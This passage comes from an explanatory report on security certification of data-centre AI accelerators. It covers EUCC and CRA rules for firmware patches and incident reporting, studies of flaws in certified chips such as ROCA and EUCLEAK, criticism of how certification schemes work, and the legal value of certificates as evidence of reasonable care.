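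If each evaluation cost $750,000, the two would add $30 to the cost of each chip sold in one year, or 0.1% of the price. Level 3 would not cover the strongest physical attackers, so the Security Target should state whether data-centre staff count as possible attackers. The second evaluation would also have to start before launch and be at least partly repeated for each new design.

The chip maker can leave the server certificate to server builders whose government customers ask for one. NIAP's profile does little to secure the links between accelerators, so a customer who splits a valuable model across several chips should ask for separate tests of those links.

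### Proposals for standards specific to AI hardware

CNAS proposed in December 2024 that NIST work with industry and standards bodies on better security standards for data-centre AI hardware. NIST would start by collecting existing work, including FIPS 140-3, S.A.F.E. and Caliptra, then find and fill the gaps that matter for AI chips. Regulators could refer to the resulting standards in their rules. CNAS also suggested that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, look into rewards for people who find flaws in AI chips.

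*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025), outlines three ways to make companies that develop AI models meet common standards. The researchers studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

| Model | Who has to comply | Who checks | Expected level of security |
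|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | A new institute in the Commerce Department, with inspections and penetration tests | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Outside assessors, under an extension of FedRAMP | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Medium to low |

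A fourth option, self-regulation with some government help, gets the lowest rating for security. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers also expect the strictest model to place the heaviest burden on industry.

None of these models would bind chip makers directly. The first could still affect them strongly, because it would require protection against attacks by foreign states, among other things. A developer could hardly meet that goal on chips whose makers exclude physical attacks, so it would have to demand more secure chips or guard its data centres very closely. The industry model would put less pressure on chip makers, since Mitch and colleagues expect an industry group to set easier requirements to attract members.

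By early December 2026, location verification had advanced further than any other part of CNAS's programme. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, and NVIDIA had announced that it would require tracking software for some foreign customers. Any work NIST had done on the gaps CNAS described had not yet changed what a maker has to certify. US buyers still rely on FIPS 140-3, S.A.F.E. and NIAP's general profiles.

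RAND's first model would need a new law, which Congress had not passed. The other two models have partial counterparts. FedRAMP already leads cloud companies to demand validated cryptography from chip makers, and S.A.F.E. is an industry system of outside reviews, though those reviews cover firmware rather than AI developers. The first official security standard to cover most AI accelerators may come from Europe, where prEN 50767 will set requirements for ASICs under the Cyber Resilience Act. But the draft covers custom chips of every kind, so it may include little about rented accelerators, shared memory or the links between chips.

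## Keeping a certificate valid while firmware changes

A security certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. When the maker of a certified chip releases a security patch, the chip's owners can install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Patel describes owners in both situations.

Owners can also take a chip out of its certified configuration without installing anything. An administrator might allow an old encryption option for one customer, or turn on a debugging setting and forget to turn it off. No warning appears when this happens, and nobody is responsible for checking the settings.

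The maker has the same problem with chips it has not yet sold. Under the EUCC rules, it can sell chips as certified only if they are "strictly identical" to the certified product. From December 2027, the CRA will also bar it from selling chips with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If someone then finds such a flaw in the certified firmware, the maker can't sell chips with the old firmware, and it can't call chips with the new firmware certified until it completes one of EUCC's procedures for changes.

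### Four firmware releases a year

Suppose the example accelerator's certificate covers the whole chip, the maker releases new firmware every three months, and each re-evaluation takes six months. A re-evaluation can reuse earlier results, so it should take less time than a full evaluation.

If a vendor releases firmware every three months and each release takes six months to certify, a version 2 released in April is certified in October, when version 4 comes out. If version 1 was certified in January, then from July onwards the newest certified version is always two releases old. Customers who install every release immediately run certified firmware only from January to April, while those who wait for certification get every security fix six months late.

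At $200,000 each, four re-evaluations a year would add a bearable $16 to the price of each chip. The delay is the main problem, and it may get worse. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that advanced AI is expected to cut the time needed to find a vulnerability from days to hours. If that forced the maker to release firmware every month, the newest certified version would be six releases old.

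However, not every release needs a re-evaluation. For those that don't, the table assumes that the certification body takes two weeks to approve the change.

| The year's four releases | Months a year on certified firmware, for a customer who always installs the newest |
|---|---|
| All need re-evaluation | 0 |
| One needs re-evaluation, three need only approval | 5 |
| All need only approval | 10 |
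| All change only firmware outside the certified boundary, under a procedure approved in advance | 12 |

Even one re-evaluation a year is very disruptive, because the releases that follow contain the same unevaluated change and can't be approved until the laboratory has finished evaluating it.

### Minor and major changes

Assurance continuity is the process of carrying a certificate over to a changed product. Under EUCC, the maker sends the certification body an impact analysis report that describes each change, the evidence it affects and its effect on security assurance. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major.

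The European Commission defined minor and major changes in its December 2025 amendment. A minor change does not adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, while a major change may. After a minor change, the certification body adds a maintenance report and the existing certificate stays in force. Before the amendment, it had to issue a new certificate each time. A major change requires a re-evaluation, and several minor changes can together count as a major one.

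The Commission's examples of minor changes include editorial corrections and changes to the product's surroundings that do not alter the Target of Evaluation. Its examples of major changes include altering the Target of Evaluation to fix an exploitable vulnerability. The patches that owners need most urgently therefore take the longest to certify. They get more scrutiny because a bug fix can have unexpected effects on other functions. For example, a hurried fix to the signature check in secure boot could introduce a new flaw.

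### Releasing a patch before the re-evaluation

EUCC has a patch management procedure for urgent fixes, but the maker has to include it in the original certification. The laboratory checks that the update mechanism works as described and that changes outside the certified part can't harm it. The maker can then release patches in three situations, and has five working days to take the next step.

| What the patch does | What the maker must do | What happens to the certificate |
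|---|---|---|
| Changes only functions outside the Target of Evaluation | Report the patch to the certification body | It stays the same |
| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Send the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body updates it as needed |
| Fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects | Send the patch for re-evaluation, but customers can install it meanwhile | The certification body begins work on the changed product |

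With this procedure, owners of the example accelerator could install a critical fix immediately instead of waiting six months. They would be running firmware the laboratory hadn't finished checking, but that is usually a smaller risk than a critical hole that attackers may know about. A fix for a less serious flaw would still have to wait if it required a major change.

### When attacks improve

A certificate can also become outdated even if the chip stays the same. In a reassessment, the same laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis against current attacks, collects new evidence about the development site and reuses the results that still apply. The maker can request a reassessment. National authorities must also select at least 4% of EUCC certificates for checks each year.

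Suppose cheaper tools reduce the score of the easiest attack on the example accelerator from 24 points to 18. The chip would no longer meet AVA_VAN level 3, which requires at least 21 points, so the certification body would withdraw the chip's "high" certificate and could issue a "substantial" one. If the score were still at least 21, the body could confirm the certificate or replace it with one that expires later.

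The maker must also analyse every potential vulnerability it learns about, with an attack score where that method applies. If an attacker of the strength considered in the evaluation could exploit the flaw, and the maker can't fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. Withdrawal is a greater risk for chips than for software, because a firmware update can't change a circuit. The supplier of a certified root-of-trust chiplet must also warn the accelerator's maker about any flaw that might affect the larger chip's certificate.

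While the maker works on a remedy, the certification body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year with the national authority's permission. The maker must stop advertising the chip as certified and tell buyers why the certificate was suspended, leaving out details that would create a security risk. ENISA's website shows whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired.

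An EUCC certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period, and the maker can request a review in its last nine months. This limit doesn't apply to FIPS 140-3, NIAP or PSA Certified, so a buyer relying on one of those has to look up the expiry date separately.

### What the CRA requires after the sale

The CRA (text on EUR-Lex) requires makers to fix vulnerabilities during a support period, whether or not the product has a certificate. The period must reflect how long the product will probably be in use, and it must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. If cloud companies typically keep an accelerator for seven years, five years of support would be too short. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends before they pay.

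Security updates must normally be free, and each must remain available for at least ten years. An accelerator sold three years into a five-year certificate, for example, will need updates for at least three years after the certificate expires.

Makers must also provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. This should help with certification, since a certification body can analyse a small patch more easily than one mixed with new functions.

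The CRA has its own test, which is whether a change is a "substantial modification" that legally makes the product a new one, with a new set of obligations. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, even a security update can qualify under the Commission's final guidance if it creates risks that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, for example by adding an interface that outsiders can reach. A change can meet one test but not the other. Repairing the example accelerator's signature check would probably be a major change under EUCC but not a substantial modification under the CRA. A new network interface for tracking the chip might be a substantial modification even if it were outside the certified boundary.

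### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report two kinds of event to a national incident response team and to ENISA.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
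| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Research attacks such as *GPUBreach* and *TEE.fail* would not trigger a report by themselves. A break-in at the maker's firmware-signing system could be a severe incident, because it could lead to malicious code on customers' chips.

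According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the time limit for reporting starts when an initial assessment, not a full investigation, gives the maker a "sufficient degree of certainty" that somebody is exploiting a flaw in its product. If a cloud company reports strange behaviour on Monday morning and the accelerator maker's engineers are fairly sure by noon that it is an attack, the early warning is due by noon on Tuesday and the fuller notification by noon on Thursday. If the flaw is in the circuits and no workaround exists, the 14-day period for the final report doesn't begin. The maker must tell affected customers in any case, and the response team can do so if the maker is slow.

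A maker has to report a flaw in another company's component only if an attacker has exploited it in the maker's own product. Two companies that buy the same root-of-trust chiplet may therefore have different reporting duties after one attack. Both still have to address the flaw and, unless the supplier already knows about it, tell the supplier.

Makers file the reports on a website that ENISA runs. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the first version accepts reports only through a web form, with no automated connection. A maker that picks the wrong country's response team may have to file again, so it should identify the right team before it has an attack to report.

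### The first months of reporting

The first big test came in October 2026, when hackers took over internet-connected refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets and forced some units to defrost continuously at 50°C. Martin (2026), in *EU cyber law won't force fixes for fridge controllers*, reports roughly 700 victims and estimated losses in the tens of millions of euros. CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026), a notice from Sweden's incident response team, describes incidents in several EU countries and a new wave on 1 and 2 November.

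The makers had already stopped supporting the controllers. ENISA told Martin that makers must report attacks on such products but don't have to fix them, because the duty to fix applies only during the support period and only to products sold from December 2027. ENISA would not say whether any maker had reported the attacks. By early December there was no public count of reports under the new rules, so it is too soon to judge whether makers comply.

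The rules may have the unwelcome side effect of leading makers to end support for older products early. A year before the attacks, Danfoss told customers that it was enforcing a "hard End of Service" for old products, partly because continued support would bring new legal obligations to maintain security updates. The maker of the example accelerator could be tempted to do the same with its older chips. For chips sold after the rules take full effect, the five-year minimum limits how early support can end.

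Buyers may eventually get some information from the reports, because the EU's vulnerability database publishes a flaw once a fix exists, but only if the maker agrees. Published fixes can also go uninstalled for months. In an ENISA survey reported by Help Net Security, 45% of companies that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, so certification is not the only cause of delay.

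### Updates that leave certified functions alone

A maker can reduce the number of re-evaluations by certifying only the root of trust, because most firmware releases would then fall outside the certified boundary. But the certificate would no longer cover memory encryption or the separation between customers.

Patel's alternative is to design the product so that patches change the evaluated functions as little as possible. On the accelerator, the code that controls memory encryption and separates customers could go in one firmware file, and the code that schedules work and tunes performance in another. The maker could then update the second file often without altering the first. It should also tell customers which kinds of update keep the chip in its certified state.

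This works well for new features and speed improvements. It helps less with security patches, since fixing a flaw in the memory encryption, for example, means changing the memory encryption. For those patches, the maker still needs EUCC's patch management.

### A command that reports the certified state

Patel also proposes a command that reports whether a device is currently in its evaluated configuration. He considers this the most useful of the design changes he recommends. Cryptographic modules have long had indicators that show whether they are in an approved mode, and some makers already supply tools that check for the certified configuration. Patel doesn't report a trial of the command, but the idea is simple and could build on these existing indicators and tools.

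An AI chip with attestation could give an answer that a remote customer can verify:

1. The certification body publishes a signed file with the hashes of the certified firmware, the required settings and the certificate's current status.
2. The customer sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The root of trust signs that number together with the hashes of the firmware it started and the chip's security settings.
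4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the answer with the published file.

Cloud companies can already compare attested firmware with the hash in a S.A.F.E. report. Common Criteria certificates still lack the file in the first step. ENISA has to make clear which versions a certificate covers, but makers usually describe the certified configuration in a document written for people. Patel lists producing a machine-readable description as an open problem.

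The chip would also have to attest to more than its firmware. If it records only firmware hashes at start-up, its attestation won't show whether an administrator later turned off memory error correction or turned on a debugging mode. Attestation also can't confirm the assumptions in the chip's Security Target, such as a locked data centre with trustworthy staff. An attacker who has extracted the attestation key could make any machine appear certified.

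Six months after the maker fixed a serious flaw, an accelerator still running the original firmware might correctly report that it is in its certified state, which could mislead the customer. The customer's software should therefore check both that the firmware is certified and that it has every security fix. In the worked example with four re-evaluations a year, the firmware would hardly ever pass both checks.

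## Judging how much a certificate is worth

Even a current certificate that matches the installed firmware is only as good as the evaluation behind it. Buyers can't see most of that evaluation, but they can look at how many flaws researchers have found in certified products and at what went wrong when a certified chip failed.

### Matching certificates to published flaws

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) made the largest measurement, in *sec-certs*. They collected the public documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates (1,631 active and 3,725 archived) and wrote software to link the certificates to the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws and the products and versions each one affects.

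The software compared each certificate's title with the product names in the database. It accepted a match only if the maker and version numbers agreed and the wording was similar enough. It found a matching product name for 684 certificates (13%) and at least one known flaw for 362 (7%), of which 88 were active. Two of the researchers then checked a random sample of 100 matched certificates by hand. They found that 89% of the software's matches were correct and that 81% of the certificates had no wrong matches.

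The 7% is not a failure rate, and it is too low in one respect because many products and flaws never get into the database. Smartcard makers rarely use it, and the researchers found only two separate flaws in that category, so they left smartcards out of their further analysis. Reporting is also patchy for trusted platform modules (TPMs), the security chips that hold keys in ordinary computers, according to *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024). Smartcards and TPMs are the certified products most like an accelerator's root of trust, so the database has the least data on the products most relevant to an AI chip buyer.

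In another respect the figure is too high, because the software can't identify which parts of a product were evaluated and so includes flaws in parts that no laboratory examined.

About 59% of the flaws became public after certification, which is unsurprising, since evaluators can't look up an attack that nobody has published. The other 41% were already public. Some were probably outside the boundary or already patched, but an outsider usually can't find out which. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates that makers issued after a flaw appeared. One maker took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before its product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Several makers argued that a flaw was out of scope and gave their reasons in an impact analysis report that the public can't read.

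### Whether higher levels go with fewer or milder flaws

The study also tested whether products with stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws while their certificates were valid. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means that stricter evaluation always goes with fewer or less severe flaws.

| Measure of strictness | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
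|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02, not statistically significant | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03, not statistically significant | −0.33 |
| Scope of version tracking | −0.07 | −0.35 |

A product's AVA_VAN level was almost no help in predicting how many flaws would turn up, but flaws in products with higher levels tended to be milder. Janovsky and colleagues call the link with severity strong. "Moderate" seems fairer, because squaring the correlation of −0.34 gives about 0.12, so the AVA_VAN ranking accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the severity ranking.

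Even that link does not show that strict evaluation made the products safer, because makers choose their own level. Suppose the average severity of flaws is 5 out of 10 in careful makers' products and 8 in careless makers' products, whatever the laboratory does, and that careful makers hold 80% of the EAL4 certificates but only 30% of the EAL2 certificates. If every product has the same number of flaws, the average severity would be 5.6 at EAL4 and 7.1 at EAL2, even though evaluation had no effect.

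EAL4 average = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6

EAL2 average = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.1

The EAL4 products look much better although certification changed nothing.

The type of product could have the same effect. Flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network get higher severity scores, so a simple device with no network connection gets milder scores at any level. Researchers could also bias the results in the other direction if they spend more time on the valuable products that makers certify most strictly. The study has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't estimate what certification as a whole achieves. It would also help to follow the same products before and after their makers moved to a higher level.

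### How one flaw reaches many certificates

A certified chip often becomes a component of other certified products. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) traced 2,712 references among 5,394 certified products. They trained a model to distinguish references to a reused component from references to an older version of the same product, and it was right about 90% of the time.

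About 62% of smartcards reused a certified component, compared with 3% of products unrelated to smartcards. A dozen components supported more than 10% of all certified products. In November 2023, the ten most widely used components affected 23% of smartcards with valid certificates. In a manual check of 245 references to such components, 69% were from products that used the whole component, so a critical flaw in it would probably spread to them.

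Reusing a certified component avoids repeated evaluations and leaves references that help people trace who is affected when the component fails. But if several makers of AI accelerators bought the same certified root of trust, one mistake in it could compromise all their chips at once. A buyer that split its orders between two of those makers would reduce its risk less than it expected.

### Certified devices that failed

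Five well-known cases show what evaluations have missed. The PIN-entry devices are only a partial example, because nobody had certified them under Common Criteria.

| Case and year it became public | Certification | Kind of flaw | Time undetected | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-entry devices, 2008 | Visa approval, and for one model a private "Common Criteria" evaluation | Weak protection against tampering | Unknown | Two of the most widely used models in UK shops |
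| ROCA, 2017 | Common Criteria EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 | Chips generated keys with a recognisable pattern | At least 5 years | At least tens of millions of devices with Infineon chips |
| TPM-Fail, 2019 | Common Criteria at a high level, and FIPS 140-2 | Signing time depended on the secret key | About a year after a 2018 certificate | TPMs covered by at least six certificates |
| Minerva, 2019 | Common Criteria at a high level, and FIPS 140-2 | Signing time depended on secret data | About 7 years after a 2012 certificate | Athena IDProtect smartcards, and possibly products under 32 other certificates |
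| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Common Criteria at the highest levels | Calculation time depended on secret data | 14 years | Infineon security chips that use its cryptographic library, including those in YubiKey 5 login keys |

The ROCA flaw in Infineon's RSA key generation function let an attacker work out a private key from the matching public key, with no access to the device. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reports about 760,000 confirmed vulnerable keys, and the full paper, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, estimates the number of affected devices. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, Germany's BSI had certified the function as part of a software library, and nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. The researchers found one by studying large numbers of keys that the cards produced, without taking a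 chip apart or seeing the design.

Secrecy may have helped the flaw survive. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, note that the method for generating keys apparently never had a public review. They also quote the discoverers' complaint that certification rewards secrecy, because an attack scores more points for difficulty if it requires confidential documents. That rule is reasonable for rating a single attack, since needing such documents makes an attacker's job harder, but it also gives makers a reason to hide designs that outside experts could have corrected before millions of chips were sold.

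ROCA also showed how hard it is to trace a flaw from one certificate to another. A notice sent to EU governments in June 2017 named two affected products. Estonia did not learn until September that its identity cards were also affected, because they contained a different certified chip with the same faulty library. A buyer therefore needs to know which version of each cryptographic library a chip contains, as well as the chip's certificate number.

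The discoverers of TPM-Fail named one vulnerable certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues found six by searching for the chip's name and firmware version.

Minerva probably resulted from a mistake in combining two certified parts. The affected smartcard used a cryptographic toolbox with its own certificate from 2009. The toolbox offered both secure functions and faster ones that, according to its Security Target, had no protection against certain side-channel attacks. The smartcard seems to have used the faster ones. The maker of the example accelerator could make the same mistake with a certified root of trust if its engineers were short of time and wanted better performance.

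The security firm NinjaLab found that the EUCLEAK flaw had gone unnoticed through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. An attacker needs physical access to the chip, expensive equipment and considerable skill, but only a few minutes of measurements. NinjaLab still considers it safer to log in with an affected YubiKey than without one. Infineon had a patch by the time the flaw became public, but the patch was not yet certified. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI later issued three new certificates for TPMs with updated firmware, so the scheme did respond to the flaw after an outsider had found it.

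These cases show that chips certified at even the strictest levels can still have basic errors in how they create or use keys. The cases are famous because they were serious, so they aren't evidence of how often certified chips fail.

### The case against letting makers choose

Some critics partly blame such failures on who pays for the evaluation. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace the problem to a change in the US system. Government experts used to evaluate products for the agency that would rely on them. Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the maker selects and pays a commercial laboratory. Laboratories that kept high standards complained to the researchers that they had lost business.

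Makers also influence what the laboratory tests. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, give the example of high-security locks in the United States. The locks passed a standard for resistance to picking, which lock makers had in effect written, but were easy to open by another method that the standard ignored. IBM's 4758, a device that protects banks' cryptographic keys, was the first product to reach the top level of FIPS 140. Researchers then extracted keys through the software running on it. Most customers had not realised that the certificate covered only the hardware.

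A certificate can attract bad sellers more than good ones. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study in which websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as websites chosen at random. A seal is informative only if it costs a good seller less than a bad one. A demanding evaluation meets that condition because the maker of a weak chip must pay for a redesign before the chip can pass. If the evaluation boundary contains only a part that any competent maker can get right, good and bad makers pay the same $750,000 and the certificate does not distinguish them.

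The PIN-entry case combines these problems with secrecy. UK shops bought the devices from a list that banks had approved, and customers had to type their PINs into them. When customers reported fraud, banks often accused them of carelessness. In *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) describe buying two approved models online for less than $20 each and defeating their tamper protection with cheap everyday items. Under one of Visa's alternative requirements, this should have cost more than $25,000 per device.

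APACS, the banks' trade association, described one of the models as "Common Criteria Evaluated". GCHQ, the UK agency responsible for the scheme, replied that the device had never been certified and that GCHQ had not supervised the evaluation. APACS had approved the device on the basis of a secret report, and refused to name the laboratory or withdraw the device. The distinction between "evaluated" and "certified" is easy to miss, and even Patel, a former evaluator, calls the device certified.

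How far this criticism applies to AI chips depends on who bears the loss when a chip's security fails. Anderson and Fuloria were more hopeful about industrial control systems, because the companies that buy them are powerful, understand the equipment and bear the losses from a breach. A cloud company that buys accelerators is also powerful and knowledgeable, but most of the loss from a stolen model falls on the AI developer that rents them. The developer is in a similar position to the bank customer, but it has far more bargaining power and could insist on seeing the evaluation report before it uploads a $200 million model.

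### Testing the schemes' replies

Certification schemes have four main answers to this criticism. One is that laboratories need a licence and can lose it. As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Anderson and Fuloria give an example of why a government might hesitate to discipline one. In the late 1990s, Britain objected to French proposals for digital recorders in lorries, but an English laboratory had evaluated the French requirements. Britain gave way because a challenge would have undermined confidence in its own laboratories. This evidence is old, and EUCC's rules on supervision are too new to have much of a track record. A buyer could ask the national authority how many laboratories it has sanctioned.

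The schemes also rely on national review. GCHQ argued that its direct involvement in each certification prevents a race to the bottom. ROCA is better evidence against this argument than the PIN-entry case, because BSI had certified the vulnerable function. The PIN-entry case does not disprove the argument, since GCHQ was not involved.

Reviewers also differ in strictness. Germany and the Netherlands both require makers to have the oldest certificate in a chain of components re-evaluated every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that 23% of German certificates for products with certified components relied on a component certificate that was too old, compared with 1% of Dutch ones. Some re-evaluations may be unpublished, so the true shares may be lower. But a gap that large suggests that a maker in a hurry has reason to seek certification where the rule is enforced less strictly.

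A third reply is that laboratories share attack methods and score attacks in the same way, so each has less room to be lenient. This should help with known attacks, but it may also give every laboratory the same blind spots. If each of the 80 evaluations that missed EUCLEAK had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it was less than 2%.

chance that all 80 miss it = 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%

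Either each evaluation had much less than a 5% chance, or the evaluations were not independent. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, since laboratories reuse earlier results for a component that already has a certificate. This makes 80 certificates for products with the same library much weaker evidence than 80 fresh examinations.

The last reply is that criminals rarely break certified smartcards in practice. This has some merit, since the attack on YubiKeys takes skill and equipment that few thieves have, and they can usually find an easier target. But in 2013, Bernstein et al. broke 184 keys from government-issued smartcards whose maker advertised their certification. APACS similarly claimed that very few PIN-entry devices had been compromised, while one defendant was convicted of £2 million of fraud committed with tampered devices.

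Breaches can also go unnoticed. Bernstein and Lange guess that serious attackers had found ROCA years before the researchers did, although they offer no direct evidence. A bank eventually notices missing money, but an AI developer may not notice that a thief has copied its model, because it still has the original. The absence of reported thefts is therefore weaker evidence of security for an accelerator than for a payment card. Anderson's *Security Engineering* lists breach reports, failure statistics and insurance claims among the evidence that can help estimate how secure a product is, but hardly any of these are public for AI chips.

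The most useful number is how many flaws laboratories find and makers fix before a certificate is issued, but neither critics nor schemes have it. Those flaws are recorded in confidential reports. If evaluators typically catch ten serious flaws for each one they miss, certification is worth a great deal despite ROCA and EUCLEAK, but if the ratio is reversed, it is mostly an expensive formality. Publishing totals without naming products would help show which is true, at little risk to anyone.

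Drimer and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to reward anyone who finds a flaw in a certified product that the public has to rely on. The reward would be $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The certification body would pay it, which would give that body a reason to discipline careless laboratories. A reward that nobody had claimed after several years would also give buyers real evidence that the product is secure. Each EAL4 reward would be less than a seventh of the price of a $750,000 evaluation, so expense is a weak objection unless there are many flaws, and buyers would want to know about those.

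### Reading a certificate

Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should find the product on the scheme's official list, because "evaluated" or "compliant" in an advertisement may mean very little. Janovsky and colleagues run a free website that shows which certificates refer to one another and sends alerts when a new flaw may affect a certified product. The buyer can then make five checks, which cover the main limits of a certificate.

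| Check | Where to look | What to ask about the example accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary and assumptions in the Security Target | Did the laboratory examine the memory encryption and the separation of customers, or only the root of trust? |
| Version | The certification report and any maintenance reports | Do the chip revision, firmware and cryptographic library match the ones in use? |
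| Configuration | The maker's instructions for the certified setup | Can the cloud company reproduce those settings, and does it keep them? |
| Assumed attacker | The AVA_VAN level and the assumptions about physical access | Does the evaluation cover a skilled employee of the data centre? |
| Date | The date of the last vulnerability analysis and the certificate's current status | What attacks have researchers published since then, and has a laboratory tried them on this chip? |

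## Using certificates and records as proof of reasonable care

After a security breach, the maker of a certified chip can use the certificate as evidence that it took care. The certificate shows that an independent laboratory examined one version of the chip, within a stated boundary, and found no attack that an attacker of the assumed strength could carry out. It does not show that the victim's chip was running that version, or that the maker was right to leave a part outside the boundary, so the maker also needs its own records of what it sold, what it knew and why it made its choices.

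### Custom and compliance

A maker accused of negligence often replies that it did what the rest of its industry does. The best-known answer to that defence comes from a case about two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. A gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. A radio forecast of stronger winds had gone out about two hours before the tugs passed a safe anchorage. The crews missed it because the only radios on board were the masters' private sets, which did not work. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios.

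In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs' owner liable anyway. A receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the crews had no other way to learn of the danger. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but he refused to let an industry set its own test, because all its members may be slow to adopt a useful device. Courts still cite the case. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* includes a later ruling, from Washington State in 1974, that allowed a court to find eye doctors negligent for not testing patients under 40 for glaucoma, although their profession did not require the test.

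Chip makers commonly treat physical attacks as out of scope, and the maker of the example accelerator could cite that custom in its defence if it left out the $20 voltage sensor. The defence would be weaker if one or two rivals had fitted such a sensor. Hand thought that when some companies have found a device necessary, a court can conclude that they were right and the others "too slack". The comparison with radio is limited, though, because everyone could see that a working receiver would have received the forecast, whereas the maker's experts could dispute how many attacks the sensor would stop.

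US courts usually treat a regulation as a minimum standard, so compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that the circumstances called for more. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent. A presumption of conformity with the CRA would therefore help the maker with EU authorities but would not bind an American jury.

The regulation also has to concern the danger that caused the harm. A federal law on ships' radios was in force in 1928, but Hand found it irrelevant because it required transmitters to call for help, not receivers to hear forecasts. A certificate for the accelerator's root of trust would be just as irrelevant if the attacker got in through the memory encryption.

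Breaking a rule tends to hurt a maker more than obeying it helps. In many states, a violation can establish negligence by itself if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, though courts do not accept every rule for this purpose. When workers sued the benefits company CBIZ over a data breach, a federal judge in Ohio dismissed their claim of this type, which was based on the Federal Trade Commission Act, but let their ordinary negligence claim continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025).

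A certificate is most useful for estimating the probability of harm in the Hand formula. If the laboratory's easiest attack scored 24 points and took an expert more than a month to develop, the maker has independent evidence that theft looked difficult when it sold the chip. That evidence loses value once somebody publishes an easier attack.

### Where care is no defence

Care matters much less under US strict liability and the EU's Product Liability Directive, where even the most careful maker may have to pay for a defect.

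The maker's records can still affect whether a court finds a defect. Test reports may show that the chip was as safe as the public could expect, or that the attack used a different component. Many US courts also judge a design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer alternative, which makes much of the negligence argument relevant again. But a record that the maker considered a $20 sensor may help the claimant, because it shows a safer design was available.

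### State safe-harbour laws

*Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that "reasonable" security has no formal definition in US courts or in the market, so a company can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. Several states have responded with safe harbours, laws that limit a company's liability if it meets stated conditions. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) traces the first, Ohio's, to a 2012 data breach at the insurer Nationwide. The investigations lasted five years, and the negotiators repeatedly discussed what reasonable security was without settling it. Ohio's attorney general then asked a group of experts which security practices businesses should follow and how to make businesses adopt them. The group recommended rewarding good practice instead of trying to frighten companies into it, and the state passed its law in 2018.

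The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business a defence against tort claims, such as negligence, that blame a breach of personal data on poor security. It offers no defence against claims for breach of contract. The business must prove that it had and followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a framework on the state's list, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the ISO 27000 standards or FedRAMP. The programme must suit the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and its resources, and the business has a year to adapt when a framework changes. A company can get a certificate for ISO 27001, but NIST issues none for its framework, so a company that relies on that framework must use its own records or an outside assessment to prove conformity.

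Later laws differ a good deal in what they protect.

| State and year | Protection | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Defence against tort claims over a data breach | The business must follow its written programme |
| Utah, 2021 | Also covers claims about a poor response or late notice | No defence if the business ignored a threat it knew about |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | No protection for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
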